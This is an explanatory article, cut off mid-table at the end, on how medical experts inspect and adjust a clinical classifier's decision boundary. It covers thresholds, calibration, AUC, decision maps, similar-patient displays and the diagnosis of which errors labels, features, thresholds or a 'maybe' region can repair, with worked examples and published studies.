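# How Medical Experts Adjust a Classifier's Decision Boundaries, and How Far Their Input Can Correct It

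## What a decision boundary is and what an expert can change about it

A medical classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient and returns one of a small number of answers, usually yes or no, to a question such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether the patient will need a hospital bed. Hospitals use classifiers to support diagnosis, screen large groups of people and pick out urgent cases. The decision boundary separates the patients who get a yes from those who get a no. Two patients close to the boundary but on opposite sides can have almost the same test results, yet only one of them will go on to a biopsy.

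An algorithm first sets the boundary by fitting a formula to the records of past patients. Clinicians and other experts in the medical task often have good reason to change it. Some of the past diagnoses may be wrong, or the boundary may be in a place that makes the classifier miss too many cancers. How much an expert can do depends on the source of the error, because correcting a diagnosis in the records and moving the boundary affect different parts of the program.

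### From patient data to a decision

A classifier works on features, which are pieces of data about a patient, such as age, a blood result or the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray. During training, an algorithm takes data on past patients with recorded outcomes, called labels, and adjusts the numbers in a formula until its output fits the labels as closely as possible. The finished formula is the model. It gives each new patient a score between 0 and 1, and a separate rule turns that score into a yes if it is at or above a threshold and a no if it is below.

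Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, worked with a doctor at a New York hospital on a classifier that predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit, so that staff could prepare beds early. The team had records of 5,980 patients, 28% of whom the hospital had admitted. The only features were whether each of 398 medications had been given. They set the threshold where it produced the fewest errors.

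Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, shows what happens inside. The model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results, and squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the weights. A large positive weight means that a higher value of that feature pushes the score up.

### The boundary in one dimension and in two

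With a single feature, the boundary is one point on a line. Emergency doctors use such a point when they suspect a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. They measure D-dimer, a substance that rises in the blood when the body breaks down clots, and the usual cut-off is 500 micrograms per litre. A doctor can rule out an embolism if the result is below the cut-off and the patient has not already been judged to be at high risk. Patients with a result at or above the cut-off normally go for a CT scan. But D-dimer also rises with age. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) reports that the test spares about one in three outpatients a scan, but only one in twenty of those over 80.

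Researchers responded by adding age as a second feature. For patients over 50, the cut-off becomes age times 10, or 780 for a 78-year-old. On a graph with age on the horizontal axis and D-dimer on the vertical axis, the old boundary is a flat line at 500, while the new one is flat up to age 50 and then climbs. A 78-year-old with a D-dimer of 650 lies above the old line and below the new one. Only patients between the two lines get a different decision, so the safety of the change depends on them alone. In Righini and colleagues' ADJUST-PE study, 337 of 3,346 patients fell between the lines and had no further tests for a clot. Six of them took anticoagulants for other reasons. Of the remaining 331, one had a confirmed clot within three months.

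Another change to the same boundary looks less safe. The YEARS rule raises the cut-off to 1,000 for patients who have none of three warning signs. When researchers checked the rule on a separate group, 272 patients had none of the signs and a result between their age-adjusted cut-off and 1,000, and 6.3% of them had an embolism.

Machine-learned boundaries have the same geometry. In *Peak amplitude of the normalized power spectrum of the electromyogram*, which predicted premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, every method the researchers tried reduced to a single threshold when it used one feature, though different training algorithms could produce different thresholds. With two features, the boundary is a line or a curve. *The Univariate Flagging Algorithm (UFA)* counts warning signs of death and signs of survival for each hospital patient and plots one count against the other.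 Its developers knew that other methods could draw more complex boundaries, but they chose a straight one so that a doctor could see at a glance where a new patient falls.

Logistic regression also draws a straight line. A patient is exactly on the boundary when the score equals the threshold t, and rearranging the formula turns that condition into

w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ln(t / (1 − t))

For a threshold of 0.5 the right-hand side is 0, and for 0.10 it is about −2.2. Moving the threshold therefore shifts the line without changing its slope. Changing the slope requires new weights, which means retraining, and curving the line requires extra terms or another kind of model. In more complicated models too, the boundary consists of all possible patients whose score equals the threshold. An expert can move the boundary by changing the threshold, but this doesn't change the model or the scores it gives.

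The decision space contains all possible patients, each represented by a combination of feature values. The decision boundary divides this space into a region where the classifier's output is yes and a region where it is no. This is still true with 398 features, though nobody can draw a space with that many dimensions.

### An example with 1,000 patients

The following numbers are invented. A classifier scores 1,000 patients for a disease, and later tests show that 100 of them have it. A score exactly on the edge between two bands belongs to the higher band.

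| Score | Patients | Diseased | Healthy | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 600 | 8 | 592 | 1.3% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 150 | 11 | 139 | 7.3% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 150 | 27 | 123 | 18.0% |
| 0.30 to 0.55 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 41.7% |
| 0.55 and over | 40 | 29 | 11 | 72.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

At a threshold of 0.10, the classifier flags the 250 patients in the top three bands, of whom 81 are diseased and 169 are healthy. Of the 750 it does not flag, 19 are diseased and 731 are healthy.

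Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the classifier flags, 81 out of 100, or 81%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, 731 out of 900, or 81.2%. A doctor seeing a flagged patient wants the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 81 out of 250, or 32.4%, so about two in three flags are false alarms.

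Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is 81.2% in the example. A program that flagged nobody would score 90% but miss every case of disease. Accuracy can therefore be misleading when a condition is rare, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, includes the same warning.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 49%. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434, along with 164 women whose tumours were benign. Its sensitivity was 95%, its specificity 64% and its positive predictive value 72%. In a clinic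 where only 10% of tumours were malignant, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 23%.

All of these measures except prevalence depend on the threshold. To judge a model over all thresholds, statisticians draw the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, the share of healthy patients flagged. At a threshold of 0.55, the model in the example finds 29 of the diseased patients, with 11 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 finds 54 with 46 false alarms, 0.10 finds 81 with 169, and 0.05 finds 92 with 308. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC in the example is 0.88, counting a pair of patients in the same score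 band as half a correct ranking.

The AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The division would destroy calibration, the agreement between scores and observed rates. In a calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. The invented classifier passes a rough check of calibration, since the share of diseased patients in each score band lies within that band's limits. ADNEX was less well calibrated on the 894 women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than its scores implied. Statisticians can repair much of this with a simple correction to the scores, but it keeps patients in the same order and so cannot improve the ranking.

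### The four things an expert can change

An expert can change the labels the model learns from. In *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop* (2022), three clinicians agreed on a diagnosis for each patient because the billing codes in hospital records were not reliable enough. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* describes systems in which the algorithm picks cases for experts to label, and experts correct wrong labels or add new examples. New labels do not affect the boundary until someone retrains the model.

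The second control covers the data, the features and the form of the model. The three clinicians in the 2022 workflow also judged whether the features that weighed most in each classifier made medical sense. The model's form matters because it limits which boundaries are possible. *Beyond AUC* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026) explains that logistic regression misses curved effects and interactions between features unless someone adds them to the model, whereas methods such as random forests learn them from the data. An expert who knows that a blood value is dangerous at both extremes can ask for a curved term. All these changes require retraining, but if someone corrects a mistyped value in a new patient's record, the existing model can simply recompute the score.

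An expert can also change the threshold, which is the amount of evidence that a yes requires. Changing it needs no retraining and can make a large difference. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, tested MedGemma-27B, a model that answers questions about medical images in words. When asked whether a chest X-ray was normal, it answered no for every image. The researchers then computed a score from the probabilities the model had assigned to the words "yes" and "no", and found an AUC of 0.921. The model ranked the X-rays well, but its built-in threshold of 0.5 was too high for any of them to be classed as normal. At a threshold of 0.005, it recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays and still answered no for 69.6% of the abnormal ones. On a set of eye images, however, its AUC was 0.494, and changing the threshold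 cannot fix this because the model ranked them no better than chance.

The last thing an expert can change is the width of the maybe region, the band of cases in which the classifier gives neither answer and the patient goes to a person or for further tests. Widening it lowers coverage, the share of cases that the classifier decides alone. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) defines this region with two thresholds on the same score, and moving them requires no retraining. Some teams instead train a second model to pick the cases to hand over, as in *L2D-Clinical* (2026), where a logistic regression learns to predict when a text classifier will be wrong.

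### Changing the model and overriding it

All four controls change the classifier's output for later patients, whereas an override, in which a clinician goes against the output for one patient, leaves the boundary where it was. In the invented example, a woman scores 0.07, below the threshold of 0.10, so the classifier does not flag her. Her doctor knows of a family history that is not among the features and orders the test anyway. The classifier will still not flag the next patient who scores 0.07. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch this woman without her doctor's help, but it would also flag the 149 other patients in her band, most of them healthy. Overrides can improve the model only if someone collects them and uses them as labels in retraining.

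The law also distinguishes between overriding a classifier's output and changing the model. Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, according to the July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 14*. Changing the model is largely up to the manufacturer. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, gives the example of an intensive-care alarm whose maker retrains it to reduce false alarms without losing more than a set amount of sensitivity. The maker can go ahead if the FDA has approved a plan for that change in advance. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps the system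 of advance plans. An update may go to every device in use or only to those in one hospital.

A doctor's extra knowledge changes a decision only if it moves the patient across the decision boundary. At a threshold of 0.10, an examination finding that raises a patient's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 leaves the decision unchanged, but one that raises it from 0.08 to 0.12 reverses it. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) define boundary regret as the benefit lost by keeping the model's decision after hearing the expert. They prove that its average over everything the expert might say equals the value of asking the expert. They also estimate it for five radiologists and an X-ray classifier on 500 chest images, looking at the tenth of cases in which radiologist and model disagreed most. On average, the radiologist's opinion made no difference to the decision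 in 11.2% of those cases when the threshold was 1/2, and in 97.4% when it was 5/6.

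## Inspecting where the model draws its lines

An expert who suspects that a classifier's boundary is in the wrong place needs to know which patients lie near it and how those on one side differ from those on the other. A graph is enough to show this when the classifier uses only two features. Most medical classifiers use far more, so an expert who doesn't program has to rely on software that gives a partial view. Some programs flatten the decision space into a picture. Others change a patient's data until the classifier's answer changes, or find similar past patients. An expert who doesn't know what a view leaves out may try to correct a fault that the model doesn't have.

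### Decision maps

A decision map is a flat picture of the decision space, coloured according to the classifier's answers. To make one, a program called a projection first places every patient in the data as a dot on a flat surface, keeping similar patients close together as far as it can. A second program, the inverse projection, learns to go the other way. For any spot on the surface, it produces a full set of feature values, in effect inventing a patient who could belong there. The classifier then gives its answer for the invented patient at each pixel, and the software colours the pixel to match. If P⁻¹ stands for the inverse projection and f for the classifier, the colour of pixel p is

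colour(p) = f(P⁻¹(p))

The boundary appears wherever two colours meet. Large zones with smooth borders suggest that the classifier separates the groups easily, while ragged borders and small islands of colour suggest that it has difficulty. An expert can point at an island to see the patients in it.

An island may also come from the projection, which can put a dot among others that it does not resemble. *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, 2019) gives two other possible causes: the classifier made a mistake there, or similar cases really belong to different groups. The researchers trained four classifiers to tell pictures of T-shirts from pictures of ankle boots and drew maps with 28 projection methods. The task was so easy that the classifiers made almost no errors, so every map should have had two clean zones,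 but several methods produced ragged or broken ones. The researchers could remove many false islands by deleting the 15% to 20% of dots that the projection had placed worst.

Distances on the map can also mislead, as an invented case shows. A classifier uses three blood markers, A, B and C, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average. It answers yes when A + 2B + 2C is at least 3. The map shows only A and B, and its inverse projection fills in the average value of C, which is 0. On the map, the boundary is therefore the line A + 2B = 3. A patient with A = 1, B = 0.9 and C = −2 appears just on the no side of that line, because A + 2B comes to 2.8. With C included, the total is −1.2. The distance to the boundary is the shortfall divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

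on the map: (3 − 2.8) / √(1² + 2²) = 0.09

in the full space: (3 + 1.2) / √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 1.4

The patient looks like a borderline case on the map but is about 16 times as far from the boundary as the map shows. Another patient with the same A and B but with C = 2 would appear at the same spot, and the classifier would output yes for that patient.

Projections such as t-SNE and UMAP, which are popular for decision maps, also lose information. *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) tested three ways of making these maps. Except very close to the real data points, the invented cases that the pixels represent always lay on a thin sheet inside the decision space. The border on the map is where this sheet cuts through the real boundary. A map of a space with hundreds of dimensions therefore shows only one slice of it, and the classifier may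 behave differently everywhere else.

To compare the maps with the real decision boundaries, Wang and Telea trained six classifiers on measurements of iris flowers, using only three features so that they could draw those boundaries. One classifier, a decision tree, had a zone in two separate pieces, and only one of the three maps showed both. In a later paper, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, the same researchers tried six methods, and none of the maps showed both pieces. Two of the methods also drew jagged borders for classifiers whose real boundaries were smooth. No other method is an obvious choice, since *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (2023) had found that none of three leading techniques was consistently better than the others.

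Work from 2026 has improved the maps without removing the basic limit. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) measured how often a case's dot lay in a zone of the colour that matched the classifier's answer for that case. For a classifier that read digits in colour photographs with 95.3% accuracy, the figure for an ordinary map was only 25.3%, so the map could make an accurate classifier look as if it were failing. Arranging the dots by Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output, placed cases the classifier treated alike close together and raised the figure to 85.4%. But on photographs of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships, both kinds of map stayed below 50%, and the new kind was slightly worse.

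In the better map of the digits, threes and sevens each had several separate zones. The researchers looked at the images in these zones and found that the zones differed in whether the digit was lighter or darker than its background. A radiologist might similarly find that a classifier has separate zones for images from different scanners.

*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user pull the sheet towards a chosen case to see other parts of the space, although the map still shows only one sheet at a time. Software can also mark where neighbouring pixels stand for very different cases, because the map is unreliable there. For a clinician, a decision map is most useful for finding groups of patients to look at more closely, but it is poor evidence of how near any one patient is to the boundary.

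### Cases on the other side of the boundary

Software can estimate the real distance using all the features. Rodrigues and colleagues take a case, find the most similar case that the model classifies differently, and search along the straight line between them. In the example with 1,000 patients, the search could start with the woman who scores 0.07 and the most similar patient above the threshold of 0.10. The program invents a patient whose values are all halfway between theirs. If the invented patient scores 0.11, the boundary lies between the invented patient and the woman, so the program next tests the point halfway between those two. Rodrigues and colleagues halve the gap five times, which narrows the position of the boundary to 1/32 of the original gap.

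The woman and the invented patient just across the boundary are almost identical, but the model gives them different answers. The differences between them are one set of changes that would turn her no into a yes. Other sets may do the same, and some may be smaller, because the program has searched in only one direction.

Other methods search in every direction for the smallest change that reverses the model's answer, and researchers call the resulting case a counterfactual example. The result depends on what "smallest" means, which *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes as an open question. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether five years of age is a bigger change than five points of blood pressure. The example may also describe an impossible patient, whose weight and height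 do not match her body mass index. In neural networks, the change may be too small to mean anything. Rodrigues and colleagues tested a network trained on pictures of clothes and could reverse its answer for almost every image with a tiny alteration. Such a case shows that the model is fragile, but it gives a doctor no medical reason for where the boundary lies.

### Plots of risk against one feature

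A simpler way to explore the boundary is to change one feature at a time. The software varies that feature from low to high in a patient's record, keeps the rest of the record the same, and plots the model's score at each value. The patient's classification changes where the curve crosses the threshold. Many programs do this for every patient in the data and plot the average. Doctors can easily read the average curve and compare it with what they know, such as whether risk should keep rising with a blood value or level off. With some kinds of model, they can also edit the curve.

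The average curve hides any case in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Under the age-adjusted D-dimer rule, for example, the answer changes from no to yes at 500 for a 40-year-old and at 780 for a 78-year-old. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average curve for these two patients is 0 up to 500, 0.5 from there to 780, and 1 above that. A result of 600 is a yes for the younger patient and well on the no side for the older one, but a doctor looking at the average might conclude that it is borderline. Separate curves for each patient would show the two thresholds. They can still include impossible patients, such as a pregnant woman of 80 on a curve for age, because the software changes one value and leaves related ones as they were.

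### Similar patients from the past

Comparing a new patient with similar past patients has the advantage of using real cases. Software can find these patients by comparing features directly, but with a neural network it usually compares the numbers the network computes just before its answer. Cases with close numbers are neighbours, so the display shows which cases the network treats as similar. If the neighbours have different diagnoses, the new patient is probably near the boundary.

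Suresh and colleagues at MIT tested such a display on a classifier that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG) into a normal type and three abnormal ones. Its accuracy was 98.3% overall but only about 70% for two of the abnormal types, which were rare in the training data. The network turned each beat into 32 numbers, and the software found the 50 nearest of the 81,123 beats used in training. It showed how many neighbours belonged to each type and overlaid their traces. The prediction was the most common type among the neighbours.

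Eleven physicians and three medical students used the neighbour display and a more conventional one, in random order. The more conventional display showed the predicted type and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the trace that mattered most to the prediction. Participants then used the neighbour display again with an added editor, which let them stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and see how the neighbours changed. Each display came with 12 beats, and the prediction was wrong for four of them.

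With the conventional display, participants agreed with 73% of the wrong predictions and 64% of the correct ones. With neighbours, they agreed with 48% and 70%, and adding the editor made little difference (50% and 67%). The neighbours seem to have helped people notice errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were 14 participants and four wrong predictions per display. Participants always used the editor last, so practice may have affected its results. When they doubted a wrong prediction, they often asked for more information about the patient instead of rejecting it.

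The participants' comments explain some of the difference. The highlights showed them where the classifier had found something but not what it was. One asked whether the height or the width of the trace mattered. With the neighbours, they could look for a familiar sign, such as a P wave (the small bump before the main spike), and check which group of neighbours had it. Ten participants used the editor to test a specific idea. One expected that stretching a narrow beat would make its neighbours more normal, and it did.

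A neighbour display cannot compensate for gaps in the data. One abnormal type accounted for only 2.7% of the training beats, so a beat of that type might have few good matches. Participants did not realise that this was why some neighbours looked wrong. Some beats that looked the same also had different labels, because the physicians who labelled them had seen the beats that came before and after each one. Several participants noticed these differences and asked what the labels were based on.

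Software may also measure similarity in a way that doesn't match a clinician's judgment. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built SMILY, a search program for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. The pathologist gives it an image, and it finds similar images from past patients, along with those patients' diagnoses. If the results are similar in the wrong way, the pathologist can select one region of the image, pick out good results and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands.

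The slider works by geometry. A neural network represents each image as a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Pathologists mark which images contain fused glands, and a simple classifier draws a flat boundary between those with the concept and those without. The direction at right angles to this boundary, V, is the direction of more fusion. If q is the point for the pathologist's image, moving the slider to 0.5 makes the program search around

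q + 0.5V

Twenty labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set. The extent of gland fusion helps to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer, so a pathologist can move the slider and see where the past diagnoses change from one grade to the other. This shows a boundary in earlier pathologists' judgements, since SMILY itself makes no diagnosis. At its highest setting, the slider sometimes wrongly returned images of harmless tissue with small dots that resembled very fused glands.

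Twelve pathologists each examined six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary image search. They rated the images they found with SMILY 4.7 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary search. All 12 preferred SMILY, and they trusted it more. The study found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but with only 36 diagnoses per program, it could have missed a small effect in either direction. None of the tools altered the network, so the next user would get the same initial search results. Cai and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, since a pathologist who keeps adjusting a search can end up collecting images that support a first guess.

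### Confidence groups and Rhino-Cyt

The usual way to choose which cases an expert inspects is to group them by the classifier's confidence. For a yes-or-no classifier, the software can measure how far each score is from the threshold. This grouping finds the cases that the classifier cannot easily separate, but it hides confident mistakes. In the example with 1,000 patients, the low-confidence group might contain the 300 with scores from 0.05 up to 0.30, on either side of the threshold of 0.10. Reviewing them would turn up 11 of the 19 diseased patients whom the classifier misses. The other eight have scores under 0.05, so they are in a group of 600 that a busy doctor would probably skip.

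Rhino-Cyt is a program that finds cells from the lining of the nose in a digital image and sorts them into nine types. A specialist normally counts the cells of each type by examining 50 areas of a slide under a microscope, which takes about 15 minutes. *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology* (Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues, 2024) describes a redesign that lets doctors question and change the program's output by combining confidence groups with explanations they can correct.

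The new screen groups all the cells of one type by low, medium or high confidence. When a doctor confirms a cell, it moves to a fourth group for verified cells. Selecting a cell brings up a short written explanation based on features such as colour, and the doctor can also open examples of other cell types for comparison. If the explanation gives the cell's colour as red and the doctor sees purple, the doctor can correct it.

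Doctors can edit the explanations because the model works in two stages. First, neural networks turn the image into features that a doctor would recognise. Then a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about those features, chooses the cell type. The explanation comes only from the tree's questions, so a doctor can see that the model treated the cell as red but not why.

A corrected colour becomes a training example for the network that recognises colour, while a corrected cell type becomes one for the tree. A doctor may also be able to switch off a feature that the tree should not use. Keeping the network and the tree separate helps to locate an error. If the colour is wrong, the program has put the cell in the wrong part of the decision space, and the boundary may be fine. If all the features are right but the cell type is still wrong, the tree's boundary is a more likely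 cause.

Nine physicians from Italian hospitals, none of whom had used the program before, compared the redesigned version with the original. They looked for misclassified cells in four tasks with each version, while the researchers recorded what they did and said. The average workload was 25.0 out of 100 with the original and 23.7 with the redesign. The two versions did not differ significantly in workload, trust or willingness to use the program. The researchers had prepared the outputs for the test and deliberately included misclassified cells, so the study did not measure any gain in accuracy. It also did not test whether the doctors' corrections would improve the model after retraining.

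The physicians' behavior is more informative than the scores. They readily corrected cell types but rarely edited explanations. Most of the experienced physicians ignored the explanations and judged the cell by eye, while one with two years' experience found them helpful. Three could not tell which cell in a crowded image an explanation referred to. Two wanted the program to use additional features, such as whether eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, had released granules, which is a sign of allergy. Another pointed out that an expert may be able to rule out one cell type without knowing the correct one. The program would need a way to record that answer, and retraining would have to lower the probability of the rejected type without favoring any particular alternative.

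Correcting a cell took one click in the original and two steps in the redesign, and the physicians completed noticeably fewer corrections with the redesign. If a team wants corrections from busy doctors, it may lose more of them by adding a step than it gains by adding an explanation.

### An inspection session

These methods work best together because each can be used to check another. A session with one clinician and one software operator could go as follows.

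1. Choose about 40 patients with known outcomes. Take most of them from just above and just below the threshold, but include some with very high and very low scores, and some whom the classifier is known to have got wrong.
2. Show the clinician each record without the score, and write down the clinician's own answer and reasons. People who see the model's answer first may talk themselves into it, as seven of the 14 participants did in the ECG study.
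3. Reveal the score and the nearest past patients. Ask whether they are similar in a way that matters medically and whether their labels look right.
4. Where the clinician and the classifier disagree, change one feature at a time and find the value at which the answer changes. If the software also generates a case across the boundary, ask first whether such a patient could exist.
5. Look at a decision map for groups of errors that the single cases did not reveal. Before acting on a pattern, check it on a map made by another method and in the patients' records.
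6. For every disagreement, record the patient, the clinician's reason and the suspected cause, such as a wrong label, a wrong value, a missing feature or a badly placed threshold. Allow "not this, but I don't know what" as an answer.

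## Working out which errors an expert can repair

An inspection session produces a list of patients on whom the clinician and the classifier disagree. The team needs to know the cause of each disagreement before attempting repairs, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause can take weeks and change nothing. For instance, relabelling patients will not help if the classifier never receives the blood test result that would tell them apart.

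Sometimes the classifier is right and the recorded outcome is wrong. In *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, researchers examined all 134 apparent false alarms among 29,788 predictions that a language model made from patients' records. They attributed 38 to the model. After a radiologist reviewed the other 96, they attributed 32 to limitations of the study. If their three categories cover every case, the cancer registry was wrong in the remaining 64. Retraining the model to agree with the registry on all 134 patients would have taught it to repeat those errors.

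### Six kinds of error

The errors of a medical classifier fall into six groups, though one patient can belong to several.

A cut-off is wrong when the scores rank patients sensibly but the threshold is too high or too low. Labels cause errors when past diagnoses were wrong, or when too few patients of some type have a label at all. A feature is misleading when it accompanied the disease in the training data for an unrelated reason. For example, a classifier might respond to traces of the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Information is missing when the features don't include the fact that distinguishes two patients. Some patients are unlike anyone in the training data, such as children whose X-rays go to a classifier trained on adults. Experts may also disagree about a case even when they have the whole file, so there is no agreed answer for the classifier to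 match.

| Error | Labels | Data, features and form of the model | Threshold | Maybe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cut-off | No | No | Yes | Partly: it catches cases near the cut-off |
| Wrong or missing labels | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misleading features | Sometimes: labelled counterexamples help | Yes | No | No |
| Missing information | No | Yes, if staff can record it | No | Yes, if a person or a test can supply it |
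| Patients unlike the training data | Yes, once enough of them have labels | Sometimes | Only if the ranking still holds | Only if their scores fall inside it |
| Experts disagree | No: labels can only record the disagreement | No | No | Yes: a person makes the decision |

A few simple checks will sort most of the listed errors. Someone first confirms the outcome and the values in the patient's record. Software can help find wrong labels, but *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that a common method for medical images misses many of them in exchange for raising few false alarms.

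Next, a second expert who doesn't know the outcome looks at only the data the classifier had. If this expert gets the answer right, the data contained enough information and the model failed to use it, which points to the labels, the features or the form of the model. If the expert needs the rest of the patient's file to get it right, the classifier's data lacked necessary information. If several experts still disagree after reading the whole file, no correction to the model will settle the case.

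Reviewers' comments often contain clues of this kind. The radiologists in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* described some findings the system missed as doubtful, which suggests that experts might disagree about them. They noted that others were visible only on the side view, so any classifier that reads only the front view would lack that information. Some of the misses may also have done little harm. The system missed 38 opacities (pale patches that can be a sign of disease), but in 25 of those exams it still reported an abnormality.

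*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals record each failure in four parts: what triggered it, how the system produced the risk, how it affected the patient's care, and how it will be corrected. Recording the cause separately from the correction makes it easier to notice when the correction doesn't fit the cause.

### Why moving the threshold leaves the ranking unchanged

In the example with 1,000 patients, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 finds 11 of the 19 missed patients but also flags 139 more healthy ones, or about 13 extra false alarms for each extra case. The other eight score under 0.05, as do 592 healthy patients. Lowering the threshold to 0 would find those eight, but it would flag everyone, adding 74 false alarms for each extra case.

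A threshold applies to every patient, so to flag a diseased patient who scores 0.04, the team also has to flag every healthy patient who scores 0.04 or more. Avoiding those false alarms would require changing the order of the scores, which a new threshold doesn't do.

The AUC depends on nothing but this order. The example contains 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient is in the higher score band in 73,380 of them, and 10,780 are ties:

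AUC = (73,380 + ½ × 10,780) / 90,000 = 0.88

The AUC calculation compares patients' scores only with each other, so the AUC is 0.88 whether the threshold is 0.10, 0.05 or any other value. Moving the threshold selects a different point on the same ROC curve.

In logistic regression, changing the constant w₀ has the same limitation. Adding 0.75 to it produces the same decisions as lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05. Every patient's total rises by the same amount, so the ranking of patients stays the same.

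### More patients, another model or new information

The eight patients with scores under 0.05 need to rank higher, and only a change to the model or its data can achieve that. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a model's error into three parts with different remedies. Variance is the error from training on one particular sample of patients, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises when the model's form cannot fit the true pattern, as when a straight boundary is used for a blood value that is dangerous at both extremes. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features, so reducing it requires new features.

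A learning curve helps to separate them. The team trains the model on larger and larger samples and measures its error each time. For large samples, the error usually follows

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training patients, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the level at which it stops. Suppose that a model's error is 20% with 1,000 patients, 16% with 4,000 and 14% with 16,000. The part above 12% halves whenever the sample quadruples. Labelling 48,000 more patients, for a total of 64,000, would bring the error down to about 13%, and no number of patients would bring it below 12%.

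That floor consists of bias and noise. If a more flexible model gets below it, part of the floor was bias. If several very different models stop at the same level, the cause is probably the features. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate from samples of realistic size, so the 12% would be a rough guide.

The researchers also looked for types of patient on whom a model did especially badly. Their model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Its error rate ranged across ethnic groups from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among heart patients. A team could collect more cases or new features for these patients first. The researchers did not add features themselves, so their results don't show how much such a repair would improve the model.

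A learning curve applies to new patients only if they resemble the old ones. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that works well at the hospital where researchers developed it and badly at another. Researchers can't identify the cause from the drop in accuracy alone. The second hospital might have sicker patients, or its doctors might order a blood test only when they already suspect sepsis, which would change what that feature means.

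*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) compared ways to repair a model built on insurance data. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, and only for the variables that had changed, worked better than two ways of retraining it for everyone, both of which reduced performance in other subgroups.

### Testing whether doctors know more than the data

If noise is the problem, the next step is to find out whether clinicians have the missing information. Emergency care is a good place to test this. For a patient with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, doctors can calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. According to guidelines, a patient who scores 0 or 1 can safely be sent home.

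In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) compared the score with doctors' decisions on 3,617 such patients. They counted hospitalisation as the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria.

| Who goes into hospital | Share hospitalised | Sensitivity | Specificity |
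|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |
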